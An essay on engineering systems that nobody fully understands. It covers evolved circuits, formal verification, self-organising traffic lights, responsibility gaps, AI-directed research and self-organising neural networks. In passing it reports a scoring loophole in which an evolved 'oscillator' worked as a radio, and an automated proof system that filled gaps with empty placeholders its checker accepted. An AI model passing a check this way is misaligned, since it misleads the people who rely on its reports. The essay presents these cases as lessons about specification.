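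Something in the chip must therefore have changed during the pulse. Neither the simulation nor the version built from separate chips ever reproduced the effect. After each pulse, the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, although the two circuits had the same logic diagram. Thompson and Layzell guessed that an unknown capacitance in the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but could not confirm it.

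Thompson and Layzell understood the rest of the circuit much better. When the pulse ends, one part starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and the other two parts turn the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a steady output. The delays on the connections between the parts are critical. The mysterious unconnected cells lie on or beside these connections, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as disabling those cells. So they had most of a functional decomposition, but could not explain how the circuit measures time.

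This refutes the argument as stated. When the search produced the circuit, nobody had a model of its mechanism or had foreseen how the settings would affect the output. A designer who trusted the standard digital model would even have rejected the circuit.

Thompson set a goal in advance and got a circuit that met it, which is what most people want from a design. Someone could object that Thompson only found the circuit and did not design it. If "design" means choosing each part for a reason, then design does require understanding, but only by definition, and an engineer learns nothing from that about what she can make.

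### What Thompson had to understand

Thompson did need to know how to score a circuit that could not yet do the task. His first scoring method checked only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, and those experiments failed. The successful method played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst. If i(t) is the total for burst t, the score was proportional to

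|k₁ Σ i(t) − k₂ Σ i(t)|,

where the first sum covers the 1 kHz bursts and the second the 10 kHz bursts. A circuit whose average output differed even slightly between the two tones could now score better than one whose output did not, so evolution had small improvements to build on. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. A circuit could therefore succeed with its output high for either tone, and the best circuits did switch from one arrangement to the other during the run.

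The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%. When they were equal, slight errors in adding up the voltages gave a small positive score to a circuit that merely copied its input, and the search could not get past such circuits. Thompson measured the errors and set the constants so that copying scored zero. To do this, he had to know a good deal about how an unsuccessful circuit could appear to work, though he didn't need to know how a successful one would work.

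Layzell had a more striking false success when he tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), the winning circuit worked as a radio, picking up the hum of a nearby computer and passing it to the measuring instrument without generating any signal of its own. It could win this way because the scoring method did not distinguish circuits that generated a signal from those that received one.

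In these experiments, Thompson had to understand the task and the test beforehand, but he had no functional decomposition of the circuit. He could not have predicted the effect of a given bit, and he controlled the result only by choosing what to reward. He learned the circuit's history only as it unfolded, through the data he saved. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* says more generally that evolution can do without a prior analysis of the system if somebody can supply an objective measure of its performance.

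The builder may not even know how the parts of the raw material are connected. EEJournal's *Designless brain like chips created through artificial evolution* describes a device that Wilfried van der Wiel, Hajo Broersma and their team made from up to 100 gold particles, each 20 nanometres across and acting as a transistor. The team used artificial evolution to get the outputs it wanted from this network without knowing exactly how the particles were linked, whereas Thompson had a wiring diagram.

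### Machines that came before their theories

Builders often succeeded without a theory long before computers made automated search possible. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. In 1824, Sadi Carnot published his analysis of the most work that heat can do, and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, when mathematicians were only beginning to work out how a wing produces lift. A theory that engineers could use to calculate the lift of real wings came some fifteen years later.

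These cases refute the view that a general theory must come first, but they are weaker evidence than Thompson's circuit that a system can be designed without being understood. James Watt noticed that Newcomen's engine wasted steam by reheating the cylinder at every stroke, so he added a separate chamber to condense the steam. The Wrights tested about 200 model wings in a wind tunnel they had built, and they knew which forces to measure. Watt and the Wrights lacked the physics but had working models of what mattered in their own machines, which is all the second premise requires.

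The history of steam also suggests that theory is useful once it exists. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's analysis when he developed his engine in the 1890s. In AI, however, there is evidence that relying on human understanding can hold a design back. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of research and concluded that general methods which exploit growing computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving as computers get faster.

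Sutton's first example is chess. Most researchers in computer chess had tried to build in human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, when programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that used more computation won. Researchers in computer vision once looked for edges and simple solids in images, but later switched to neural networks. Sutton thinks the pattern is hard to learn from because built-in knowledge always helps at first and satisfies the researcher. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach.

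The lesson is bitter for people who hoped that making a mind would require understanding minds. Sutton says the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity. But search is easy in his examples because a computer can score millions of attempts without help, by checking who won a game or whether a transcript matches what the speaker said. The lesson is less secure where a good score is hard to define or each trial takes a lot of time or resources. Sutton also concedes that modern vision networks keep a few built-in ideas, such as convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. He warns against building in knowledge of chess, speech or vision, but someone still has to understand search and learning well enough to make them work on a large scale.

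Havlík describes the making of neural networks as "creation without understanding", but calls the phrase somewhat exaggerated because engineers build the networks deliberately and understand the individual neurons, if not the whole. With that qualification, the phrase fits both language models and Thompson's circuit. Havlík finds this situation odd because science usually tries to explain phenomena that existed before anyone studied them, while here people are puzzled by something they made themselves.

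### Trusting a design outside its tests

A defender of the original argument can give up the claim that design requires understanding and argue more modestly that search finds something that works under the test conditions, but somebody has to know why it works to trust it under other conditions.

Thompson's circuit supports this. It generalised well to new frequencies. The search had used only two, but at normal temperature the circuit gave the correct steady output for any frequency above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz. It also worked over the 10°C range that had occurred during the run. But at 43°C the output for the fast tone began to flicker, and at 23.5°C the output for the slow tone did. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. It also performed worse on another chip of the same model.

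Chips of the same model still differ. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four modern chips of the same type. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of almost 6%. A conventional digital circuit tolerates such variation because its design rules allow for it. Those rules exclude circuits like Thompson's, but they also let a manufacturer sell a million copies of a design after testing a few.

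One response is to test under more conditions. The population that Thompson moved to the new region contained another circuit within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, taken from different batches and run at different temperatures and supply voltages. Whitley and colleagues report that he later built equipment for this, which he called the Evolvatron. This approach makes robustness part of the score, so the search favours robust circuits.

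But someone has to choose the conditions, and knowing something about the mechanism helps. Thompson had reason to expect trouble with temperature. Without a clock, the circuit could measure time only by the natural behaviour of its components, which depends on temperature. Layzell's radio would have passed any number of tests on different chips as long as the computer next to it was on. Only a person who suspected that the signal came from outside would have thought of switching the computer off.

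Tests also cover long periods of operation poorly. A circuit with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then change abruptly without any outside cause, and a search that tests each candidate for five seconds would probably miss this. Thompson and Layzell could largely dismiss this worry for the evolved circuit because they had found that every high half-cycle of the input returned the logic to the same static state, so nothing could build up in the feedback loops over many cycles. They concluded this without knowing how the circuit measured time. The modest claim that tests alone are a poor basis for trust is therefore right, but understanding one relevant fact about a system can sometimes be enough.

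### Proof as a substitute for understanding

A formal proof might provide trust with even less understanding. It is a mathematical argument written in such detail that a small program, the proof checker, can verify every step. An engineer can prove that software has a stated property for every possible input, instead of testing it on many. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem had the language model Claude write such proofs for 123 widely used software libraries. This kind of work used to take experts years.

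The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 such tests that the program would exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could not have covered them all. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also repaired bugs it found along the way.

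People can rely on a proof without understanding how Claude came up with it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. He would prefer such a proof to human review of AI-written code. Hardly anyone could review the proofs themselves, since Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts them at a billion lines, which would take almost 32 years to read at one line per second. For the property it covers, such a proof is a counterexample to the claim that trusting a system beyond its tests requires knowing why it works. Claude's search for a proof can be as opaque as Thompson's search for a circuit, and the proven property still holds for inputs that nobody has tried.

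People who rely on the proof still have to understand what it proves. A library can pass and give wrong answers. An image decoder, for example, could return a blank picture every time and still satisfy the no-crash property, unless the original test checked the picture. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have verified rather than speak of "formally verified software".

Writing down the right property is difficult in itself. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined a benchmark for AI-written code with machine-checked proofs. They found that 80 of its 161 reference specifications, which formally state what each program should do, were arguably wrong, though the benchmark's creators had accepted all of them. A program can have a valid proof that it meets a mistaken specification. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes a team that had an automated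 system translate a new result in geometry into a language for checkable proofs. The system lacked some of the necessary theory and filled the gaps with placeholders that the checker accepted but that proved nothing. It took someone who understood the mathematics to see that the statement was empty.

A proof also depends on a model of the machine that runs the program. The no-crash proofs assume one type of processor, a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a particular description of how Linux behaves. If the real machine differs in a way that matters, the guarantee may not hold. Claude's proofs reduce this risk by covering the compiled instructions that the processor executes, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

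Thompson's circuit has a simple specification: it should output 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. But proving that it does so would have required a model of the chip that included the effect by which the circuit measures time, and Thompson and Layzell had no such model. Using the digital model, they could show that the circuit returns to a static state, but not that it tells the tones apart. Formal proof could not substitute for understanding here, because a proof would have had to start from the model they lacked.

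With a trained neural network, the difficulty is mostly in stating the property to be verified, rather than in describing the system. The network's weights and arithmetic describe exactly what it computes, apart from small rounding effects. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes the general point about a popular verification tool: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Engineers can state some narrow properties, such as that a slight change in an image's brightness must not alter the network's answer, though proving even these gets harder as networks grow. But nobody knows how to specify which images show a cat in a form that a proof checker could use, and with such a specification there would be little need to train a network for the task.

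## What the engineer decides when the system organises itself

People still decide much about a system when they leave its details to search or self-organisation. Ottino saw a conflict between engineering and such systems. He wrote that engineering is "about convergence, optimum design and consistency of operation", but nobody designed the web or the metabolism of a cell. Engineers developed the components of the internet without planning how they would connect. Ottino asked whether engineers could "intelligently guide systems that want to design themselves".

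An engineer who guides a system chooses its parts and the rules by which they interact, and can often influence its environment. She also decides when to intervene and how to measure success, as Thompson did with the scoring rule for his circuit. Ganesh (2020), in *Rebooting Neuromorphic Design*, calls such an engineer a "facilitator", who gives up complete control of the system and settles for predicting some aspects of its behaviour.

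An engineer can easily overlook the environment. Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, imagine an engineer who trains a neural network to spot known troublemakers at the entrance to a city hall. It recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day in use, because the lighting is different. The engineer doesn't know which connections in the network cause the errors, but once she knows the lighting is responsible, she can retrain the network at city hall.

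### Gershenson's method

Gershenson turned choices like these into a general design method. He treats every part as an agent with a goal, such as a car's goal of crossing town without stopping. Each part i has a "satisfaction" σᵢ between 0 and 1, which measures how far it achieves its goal. The satisfaction of the whole system is

σ = f(σ₁, …, σₙ, w₀, …, wₙ),

where the weights w₁ to wₙ reflect how much each part matters and w₀ is a constant. If all the parts are alike, f can be a plain average. Usually nobody knows f exactly, but a designer can estimate it by removing or altering parts and observing the effect on the whole. In an engineered system, σ measures how well the system does the job its designer wants done, so "satisfaction" is really a score.

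Making each part as satisfied as possible may not help the whole, because one part can gain at the expense of others. Gershenson calls this friction and measures how much of it part i causes by

φᵢ = −(Δσᵢ + (n − 1)Δσ) / n,

where Δ stands for a change. He says that friction occurs when a part's gain costs other parts more than it gains. The formula fits this description if Δσ is the average change among the other n − 1 parts. Suppose a car enters a crossing late, which raises its satisfaction by 0.2, and holds up three other cars, which lose 0.1 each. Then φ = −(0.2 − 0.3)/4 = 0.025, and the positive sign indicates friction. A negative value would mean that the parts benefit on balance.

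The designer's main task is to find what Gershenson calls mediators, arrangements that reduce friction, such as traffic lights and the rules of the road. If part B gets in the way of part A, A can adapt, B can hold back, or both can compromise. A mediator can also force B to change, or it can remove B, which makes sense if B contributes little or does a lot of harm.

The method has five steps:

1. **Representation.** The designer decides what the parts and their goals are and at which levels to describe the system. She tries to choose parts that interact with each other as little as possible.
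2. **Modelling.** She devises a control mechanism that is spread among the parts and can adapt to changes.
3. **Simulation.** She compares this mechanism with conventional solutions, starting with a simple version and adding detail later.
4. **Application.** She tries it in the real world, ideally in a pilot study first.
5. **Evaluation.** She compares its performance with that of the system it replaced, and keeps improving it.

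Designers often have to go back to earlier steps because they cannot predict emergent properties before observing them. Gershenson adds that they can test a solution before they understand it, although understanding it gives them more control.

### Traffic lights without a timetable

Gershenson illustrates the method with a city's traffic lights. He measured a car's satisfaction by its speed and its waiting time at red lights, and the city's satisfaction by the averages of these over all cars and the share of cars standing still. His first simulation was a grid of single-lane streets where cars drove only east or south, and a car that left the grid on one side came back on the opposite side.

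After his first idea for controlling the lights failed, he tried a counting rule. At every time step, each red light adds the number of cars approaching it or waiting at it to a running total. When the total reaches a threshold θ, the lights at that crossing change and the total returns to zero. If θ is 40, a single car needs 40 steps to turn the light green. If three more cars join it after 10 steps, the light changes after another 8.

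A lone car therefore tends to wait until others catch up, and the group then gets green lights quickly, often before it reaches the crossing. Cars end up travelling in platoons separated by gaps, which platoons on the cross streets can use. The lights have no clock and exchange no signals, but the platoons coordinate them by triggering one light after another.

Gershenson compared this rule with two kinds of fixed timing. In one, all the lights changed together, and in the other, he staggered the changes so that a car that had stopped at one light would find the next ones green. The counting rule did much better than both in light traffic but very badly in heavy traffic, because the totals reached θ so fast that the lights kept changing. He therefore added a minimum time between changes. The new version was slightly worse than the old one in very light traffic, but it beat fixed timing in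 heavy traffic as well. At some traffic densities no car had to stop, which Gershenson had not expected. This depended on cars re-entering the grid, and it no longer happened when he let them turn at crossings.

He then added a rule to keep platoons together. The lights would not change while a car on the green street was within a set distance of the crossing, unless more than a set number of cars were approaching. He tested this version in a more realistic simulation, with traffic in four directions and a 10% chance of turning at each crossing. Compared with fixed timing, it raised average speed by 30%, halved the number of stopped cars and cut the average wait to a seventh. In heavy traffic, however, a platoon could grow so long that it blocked the previous crossing.

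These results come only from simulations that left out pedestrians and multi-lane streets. Gershenson was preparing a more realistic simulation with the Brussels transport ministry, but nobody had yet installed the system. Fixed timing is also a fairly weak baseline because it ignores traffic. A central computer that responded to traffic might do better. Gershenson thought such a computer would be too slow for a whole city, but did not include one in the comparison.

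### Self-organisation and specification

Gershenson decided what the lights should count and how long they had to wait between changes, but the traffic determined when each light changed. *Complexity Engineering* (Buchli and Santini, 2005) argues that engineers always have to strike a balance like this, which it calls the self-organisation–specification trade-off. The more they control a system, the more they suppress its ability to organise itself, but the less they control it, the harder it is to specify what it should do.

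They also put it in terms of variables. Suppose a system has N variables at some level of description. Engineers constrain Nc of them to make the system do its job, and the system's own dynamics determine the remaining Nu, so

N = Nc + Nu.

Conventional engineering is the limiting case in which Nc approaches N. A hydraulic piston, for example, contains an enormous number of molecules, but its makers constrain it to move along one line and use pressure to control its position. Buchli and Santini recommend that engineers who want to benefit from self-organisation control only a few variables and design the interactions so that the rest settle in a useful way.

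The trade-off is true by definition in the limiting case, because if engineers impose the value of every variable, the parts have nothing left to organise. Between the extremes, counting variables is less informative. Buchli and Santini note that a single voltage applied to a transistor strongly constrains a huge number of charge carriers, so Nc can look small when it is actually large. They hoped to demonstrate the trade-off on a simple model with an adjustable number of constraints, but had not yet done so.

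The tobacco mosaic virus, one of their own examples of self-organisation, counts against a strict trade-off. Its particle contains 2,130 identical protein subunits, each a chain of 158 amino acids. Biochemists can take the virus apart in a test tube, and the pieces will reassemble accurately into a working virus. The subunits' shape and chemistry determine how they fit together, so the final structure is about as precisely specified as an engineer could want, even though nobody puts the subunits in place.

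A defender of the trade-off could count every amino acid as a constrained variable. But the trade-off would then be about how much someone has to specify about the parts, and it would no longer follow that specifying the result suppresses self-organisation.

In the traffic light example, the kind of constraint seems to matter more than the number. The minimum time between changes limited the lights' freedom but improved coordination in heavy traffic, while a fixed timetable removed that freedom entirely and made traffic worse. The trade-off is therefore a tendency rather than a law. It is a useful reason not to control everything, but an engineer cannot use it to predict whether the next constraint will help.

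### Whether there can be a recipe

A designer who follows Gershenson's method still has to come up with something like the counting rule. Fromm, in *On Engineering and Emergence*, doubts that anyone can make this step systematic. A designer cannot simply assign each part a function, because the parts, like ants, may change roles. Nor can the designer rely only on working down from the desired behaviour, because the effects of the rules are hard to predict, or only on working up from the rules, because there are too many combinations to try.

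Fromm compares the task to finding a few simple functions that generate a given fractal image. One method for finding them, mockingly called the "graduate student algorithm", is to lock a student in a room with the problem and a computer until the student has finished.

Fromm's own solution is the scientific method. The designer forms a hypothesis about which rules will produce the behaviour, tests it in a simulation and revises it. The computer scientist Edgar Codd worked this way when he designed a cellular automaton containing patterns that could copy themselves. He chose simpler behaviours that he expected to combine later and wrote the rule piece by piece. When a piece had unwanted consequences in a computer test, he changed it. His automaton needed 8 states per cell, whereas John von Neumann's earlier one, designed by reasoning and a few tests worked by hand, needed 29.

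Fromm concedes that this is hardly a recipe, since it depends on human creativity and may not succeed. Its advantage over a genetic algorithm is that the designer can understand the result. He also expects a general method, if one exists, to contain Gershenson's five steps, so he and Gershenson largely agree.

Later researchers have made the work somewhat more systematic. *The future of complexity engineering* (Frei and Di Marzo Serugendo, 2012) describes a catalogue of reusable mechanisms for self-organising software. Basic mechanisms such as spreading and evaporation combine into more complex ones such as digital pheromones, which imitate the scent trails of ants. Designers can use these to build larger patterns such as ant foraging. Each entry explains what problem the mechanism solves and how to program it. Designers therefore don't have to reinvent known mechanisms, though they probably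 still need simulations to find out how a new combination behaves.

Buchli and Santini hope for a proper theory of engineering complex systems, which they think is still at the trial-and-error stage. They point out that feedback control began the same way. James Watt completed his governor for steam engines in 1788, but mathematicians did not analyse the stability of such devices until the middle of the nineteenth century. Buchli and Santini also value theorems about what is impossible, because these save engineers from futile attempts. One such theorem is that no single rule solves the density classification task on every ring. It supports Fromm's view that no recipe can guarantee success, but engineers can still have good methods for many particular problems.

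### Who is responsible

An engineer who gives up control over a system's details may seem less responsible for what it does. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* named this problem in 2004. His first premise is that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual describes how it will behave, so the operator is responsible for how she uses it, and the manufacturer is responsible if it behaves differently. But a machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own behaviour, and neither of them can predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of its actions.

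One of his examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible value, but could not have predicted this wait.

But the manufacturer chose to sell an elevator that learns by trial and error, knowing it would make mistakes. We blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel because he chose to drive while tired, even though he has no control over the car once he is asleep. Matthias anticipates this objection. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without adequate warnings, but considers that a different matter, and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. He also argues that society cannot do without learning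 machines, because tasks such as planetary exploration and medical diagnosis are too complex for simple programs that people can verify.

This reply is weaker because the manufacturer had options other than this elevator or none. It could have added a rule that sends a car to anyone who has waited five minutes, which would probably have made the average wait only slightly longer. Ottino mentions research suggesting that engineers can often remove the risk of complete ruin from a system with only a minor loss of performance.

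The designer's choice is easier to see in another of Matthias's examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer. The programmer set it up to make missed cancers very unlikely, which means more false alarms. The programmer cannot know which healthy patients will get a frightening diagnosis, but did decide that most errors would be false alarms. Matthias thinks this decision was correct and that the programmer is therefore not to blame. That seems right, but it implies that the programmer would have been to blame for a worse decision.

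Matthias argues that statistics cannot settle the matter, because even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, a given elevator may still make errors. But Buchli and Santini observe that all engineering guarantees are essentially statistical, and we usually still hold someone responsible for ordinary machines. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody could have foreseen even the type of failure, or when the machine's error rate changes as it learns.

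An engineer can choose an unpredictable method and still release a predictable product. Ronald and Sipper give the example of an evolutionary algorithm that finds a way to pack goods on a pallet. The search may be erratic, but anyone can check the packing before using it. For products whose behaviour remains surprising, such as a handwriting recogniser, they want companies to review the testing strictly before release. The company can then be responsible for that review, even if it cannot predict each error.

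Blame is also only one part of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call Matthias's problem the culpability gap and distinguish it from gaps in accountability and in active responsibility. A manufacturer may be blameless for an accident but still have a duty to explain it and to prevent the next one. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) later considered giving machines a purely legal form of responsibility and proposed five criteria for it.

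### When AI writes the code

Matthias described programmers as gradually changing from coders into creators of "software organisms" whose exact code they do not know. People at AI companies now also write less of the ordinary code. Human Progress, quoting the news site The Decoder, reports that AI generated 25% of new code at Google in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing it.

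In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI could still have written most of the code, because an engineer can decide what a program should do without typing any of it. But the figure measures how often people were involved, not how much they decided. It also counts every change equally, although one change to how a model is scored during training can matter more than hundreds of routine repairs.

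Engineers have started to hand over some of the larger decisions too. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind control part of the laboratory's computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. The laboratory has not said how large a part. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, was still far away. But in an interview reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The two statements are consistent if he meant in the interview that AI helps scientists design and train its successors.

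Agents seem to be much better at carrying out research than at having new ideas for it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could independently invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that their models had never seen. In the human-made technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the technique's performance gains. These are early results from a comparison with a single technique, which may have been an unusually good idea.

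## How self-organising neural networks are designed

Gershenson wrote the rule for his traffic lights and let the traffic determine only the timing. Designers of neural networks can leave much more to the system. In a Hopfield network, the designer calculates every weight, and only the recall of memories is self-organised. In a self-organising map, the weights also form through self-organisation, under a rule that a person wrote. In a neural cellular automaton, training also produces the rule, but a person still chooses the shape it should grow into. The makers of a large language model don't specify most of what it learns to do.

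### The Hopfield network

The physicist John Hopfield proposed his network in 1982 as a model of memory. Each of its N neurons is in state +1 or −1 and connects to all the others. The designer chooses the patterns that the network should remember, each a list of N plus and minus ones, and sets the weight between neurons i and j to

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ,

where ξᵢ is the value that a pattern gives to neuron i and the sum runs over all the patterns. Two neurons that usually agree get a positive weight, and two that usually differ get a negative one.

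To recall a memory, someone sets the neurons to a damaged version of it. The neurons then update one at a time in random order. Neuron i computes its input, hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼsⱼ, where sⱼ is the present state of neuron j, and takes the sign of the result. Hopfield proved that this always comes to rest, using a quantity he called energy:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

summed over all i and j with i ≠ j. A neuron changes only if its state and its input have opposite signs, and the change then lowers E by 2|hᵢ|. Since the network has a finite number of states, E cannot fall forever, so at some point the neurons stop changing.

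Suppose four neurons store the single pattern + + − −. Without the factor 1/N, the weight is +1 between neurons 1 and 2 and between neurons 3 and 4, and −1 for every other pair. If the network starts at + + − +, neuron 4 receives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 and switches to −. The energy drops from 0 to −6, and the network has recovered the stored pattern. The other three neurons already have the same sign as their inputs, so the order of updating makes no difference.

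The proof requires that the weight between any two neurons be the same in both directions and that neurons update one at a time. If two neurons with a positive weight between them start in opposite states and always update together, each copies the other's state, so they swap states forever.

Stored patterns also interfere with each other. When a network that holds p random patterns is in one of them, each neuron gets an input of size 1 that keeps it in place and a random disturbance of typical size √(p/N) from the other patterns. With 1,000 neurons and 138 patterns, the disturbance is about 0.37, which immediately flips about one neuron in 280, and each wrong neuron disturbs the rest. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated that the limit for large networks is about 0.138N patterns. Just below this limit, the network recalls patterns with fewer than 2% of the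 neurons wrong. Above it, recall breaks down for all the patterns, not only the latest ones.

The designer of a Hopfield network thus has a formula that solves the inverse problem without search, a proof that the network will settle, and a good estimate of how many patterns it can store. But the network can also settle into states the designer did not intend, such as the exact opposite of a stored pattern or a blend of three stored patterns.

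### Kohonen's self-organising map

The Finnish computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen published his map in the same year. It consists of units in a row or a grid, each with a list of weights as long as the input. For every input x, the computer finds the unit c whose weights are closest to x. It then moves that unit and its neighbours on the grid towards the input:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α g(i, c) (x − wᵢ).

The learning rate α sets the step size, and g is 1 for the winning unit and smaller for units further from it on the grid. For example, a row of four units could receive the input (1.0, 0.4), with α = 0.5 and with g equal to 0.5 for the winner's immediate neighbours and 0 for units beyond them.

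| Unit | Weights before | Distance from input | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.03 | (0.1, 0.9) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.45 | (0.7, 0.55) |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.28 | (0.9, 0.3) |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.60 | (0.55, 0.4) |

Unit 3 wins and moves halfway to the input. Units 2 and 4 move a quarter of the way because they are next to the winner, even though unit 4 was not particularly close to the input. As α and the neighbourhood slowly shrink over thousands of inputs, neighbouring units come to respond to similar inputs. In the 1990s Samuel Kaski and Kohonen trained such a map on 39 World Bank indicators of living conditions for each country, and countries with similar levels of welfare ended up near each other, although the map was given no labels for which countries were rich.

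The designer specifies the grid, the update rule and the schedule for shrinking α and the neighbourhood. She can expect neighbouring units to be similar and more units to end up where the data are dense, but she can't predict which corner of the map the rich countries will occupy, because that depends on the random starting weights. If the neighbourhood shrinks too early, the map may stay twisted. These maps have less theory behind them than the Hopfield network. In 1987 Marie Cottrell and Jean-Claude Fort proved that a row of units sorts itself when each input is a single number, but their proof doesn't extend to the two-dimensional maps that people mostly use. Edgar Erwin and colleagues later showed that the rule does not in general reduce any single energy function, so Hopfield's argument doesn't apply.

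### Growing a form from one cell

A person had to devise the local rule for each of these networks. Earlier, a genetic algorithm found such rules for cellular automata, but there are soon too many possible rules to search this way. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) note in *A New Kind of Network?* that even a grid of two-state cells that see only a 3 × 3 neighbourhood has 2⁵¹² possible rules. A neural cellular automaton replaces the rule table with a small neural network, which engineers can train by gradient descent, adjusting its weights step by step in the direction that reduces the error.

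Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020), in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, introduced the method with pictures of lizards, butterflies and other emoji. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three are its colour, one records whether it is alive, and the other 12 have no fixed meaning, so training can put them to any use. At each step, a cell takes its own 16 numbers and measures how each of them changes across its neighbourhood from left to right and from top to bottom. This gives 48 numbers, which go into a network with about 8,000 parameters (its adjustable numbers, mainly weights). The output is the change to the cell's own state:

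sᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ(t) + f(neighbourhood of i at time t).

Every cell uses the same f. To avoid relying on a central clock, each cell skips a step with probability ½.

Training starts from one living cell on an empty grid. After the automaton has run for 64 to 96 steps, the computer compares its colours with the target picture. The designer doesn't specify what the cells should do at the steps in between. The computer then works backwards through all the steps to find how each parameter of f contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

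The first automata grew the right picture, but when Mordvintsev and colleagues ran them for longer than in training, some patterns died out and others kept growing. Training had not made the target a stable state, as a stored pattern is in a Hopfield network, and no formula could do so. The team instead kept a pool of 1,024 states. In each round of training, they took a sample from the pool, replaced its worst state with a fresh seed, ran the automaton from each state and put the results back. The automaton then had to learn to keep a finished picture and correct a faulty one, as well as grow one from a seed.

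Some of these automata could also repair damage. The lizard regrew fairly well after the researchers cut parts away, although nobody had trained it to. Quanta Magazine reports that this spontaneous regeneration was Mordvintsev's first hint that the work was promising. However, other automata with the same training settings responded quite differently to the same cuts. To make repair reliable, the team had to train for it by erasing random circles from some of the pool states before each round. The automata then also recovered from rectangular cuts, which had not been part of the training.

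*Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trained automata to regrow damaged textures and found that they could also join two textures smoothly without being trained to. But the results can be unexpected if the textures differ greatly in scale, or if one has horizontal stripes and the other has vertical ones.

A designer can also choose how much information to put into the starting state. In *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation*, Montero, Najarro and colleagues (2026) trained one rule to grow 20 emoji and a second network to paint a different starting pattern for each. They modelled this on embryos, in which the mother's proteins mark out the body's axes before the cells begin to organise themselves. Cells updated with probability 0.75 in training, and lowering this to 0.25 afterwards barely degraded the pictures. A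 comparison automaton, which relied on its rule alone to produce the differences between pictures, soon failed as this probability fell. With the same total number of parameters, the version with starting patterns also stored up to 16 pictures more accurately.

Many of the starting patterns looked like rough sketches of the target. But when Montero and colleagues made the second network more powerful, the final pictures improved while the starting patterns came no closer to the target. They conclude that the patterns put the automaton on an easier path to the target. Reliability also depended on training with cells that sometimes missed updates. Both versions did badly when cells missed updates if every cell had updated at every step during training.

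In these automata, the designer specifies the final form but not how the automaton grows it. Sato, Masumori and Ikegami (2026), in *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation in the Developmental Dynamics*, trained 48 automata on three emoji, with eight random seeds for each combination of emoji and updating method. All 48 grew their target. The 16 numbers in each cell formed groups with similar spatial patterns, but the number of groups and their members varied even between automata that differed only in their random seed. Growth did not always move steadily towards the target. When all cells updated together, the smiley was further from its final form at steps 10 to 15 than at the start.

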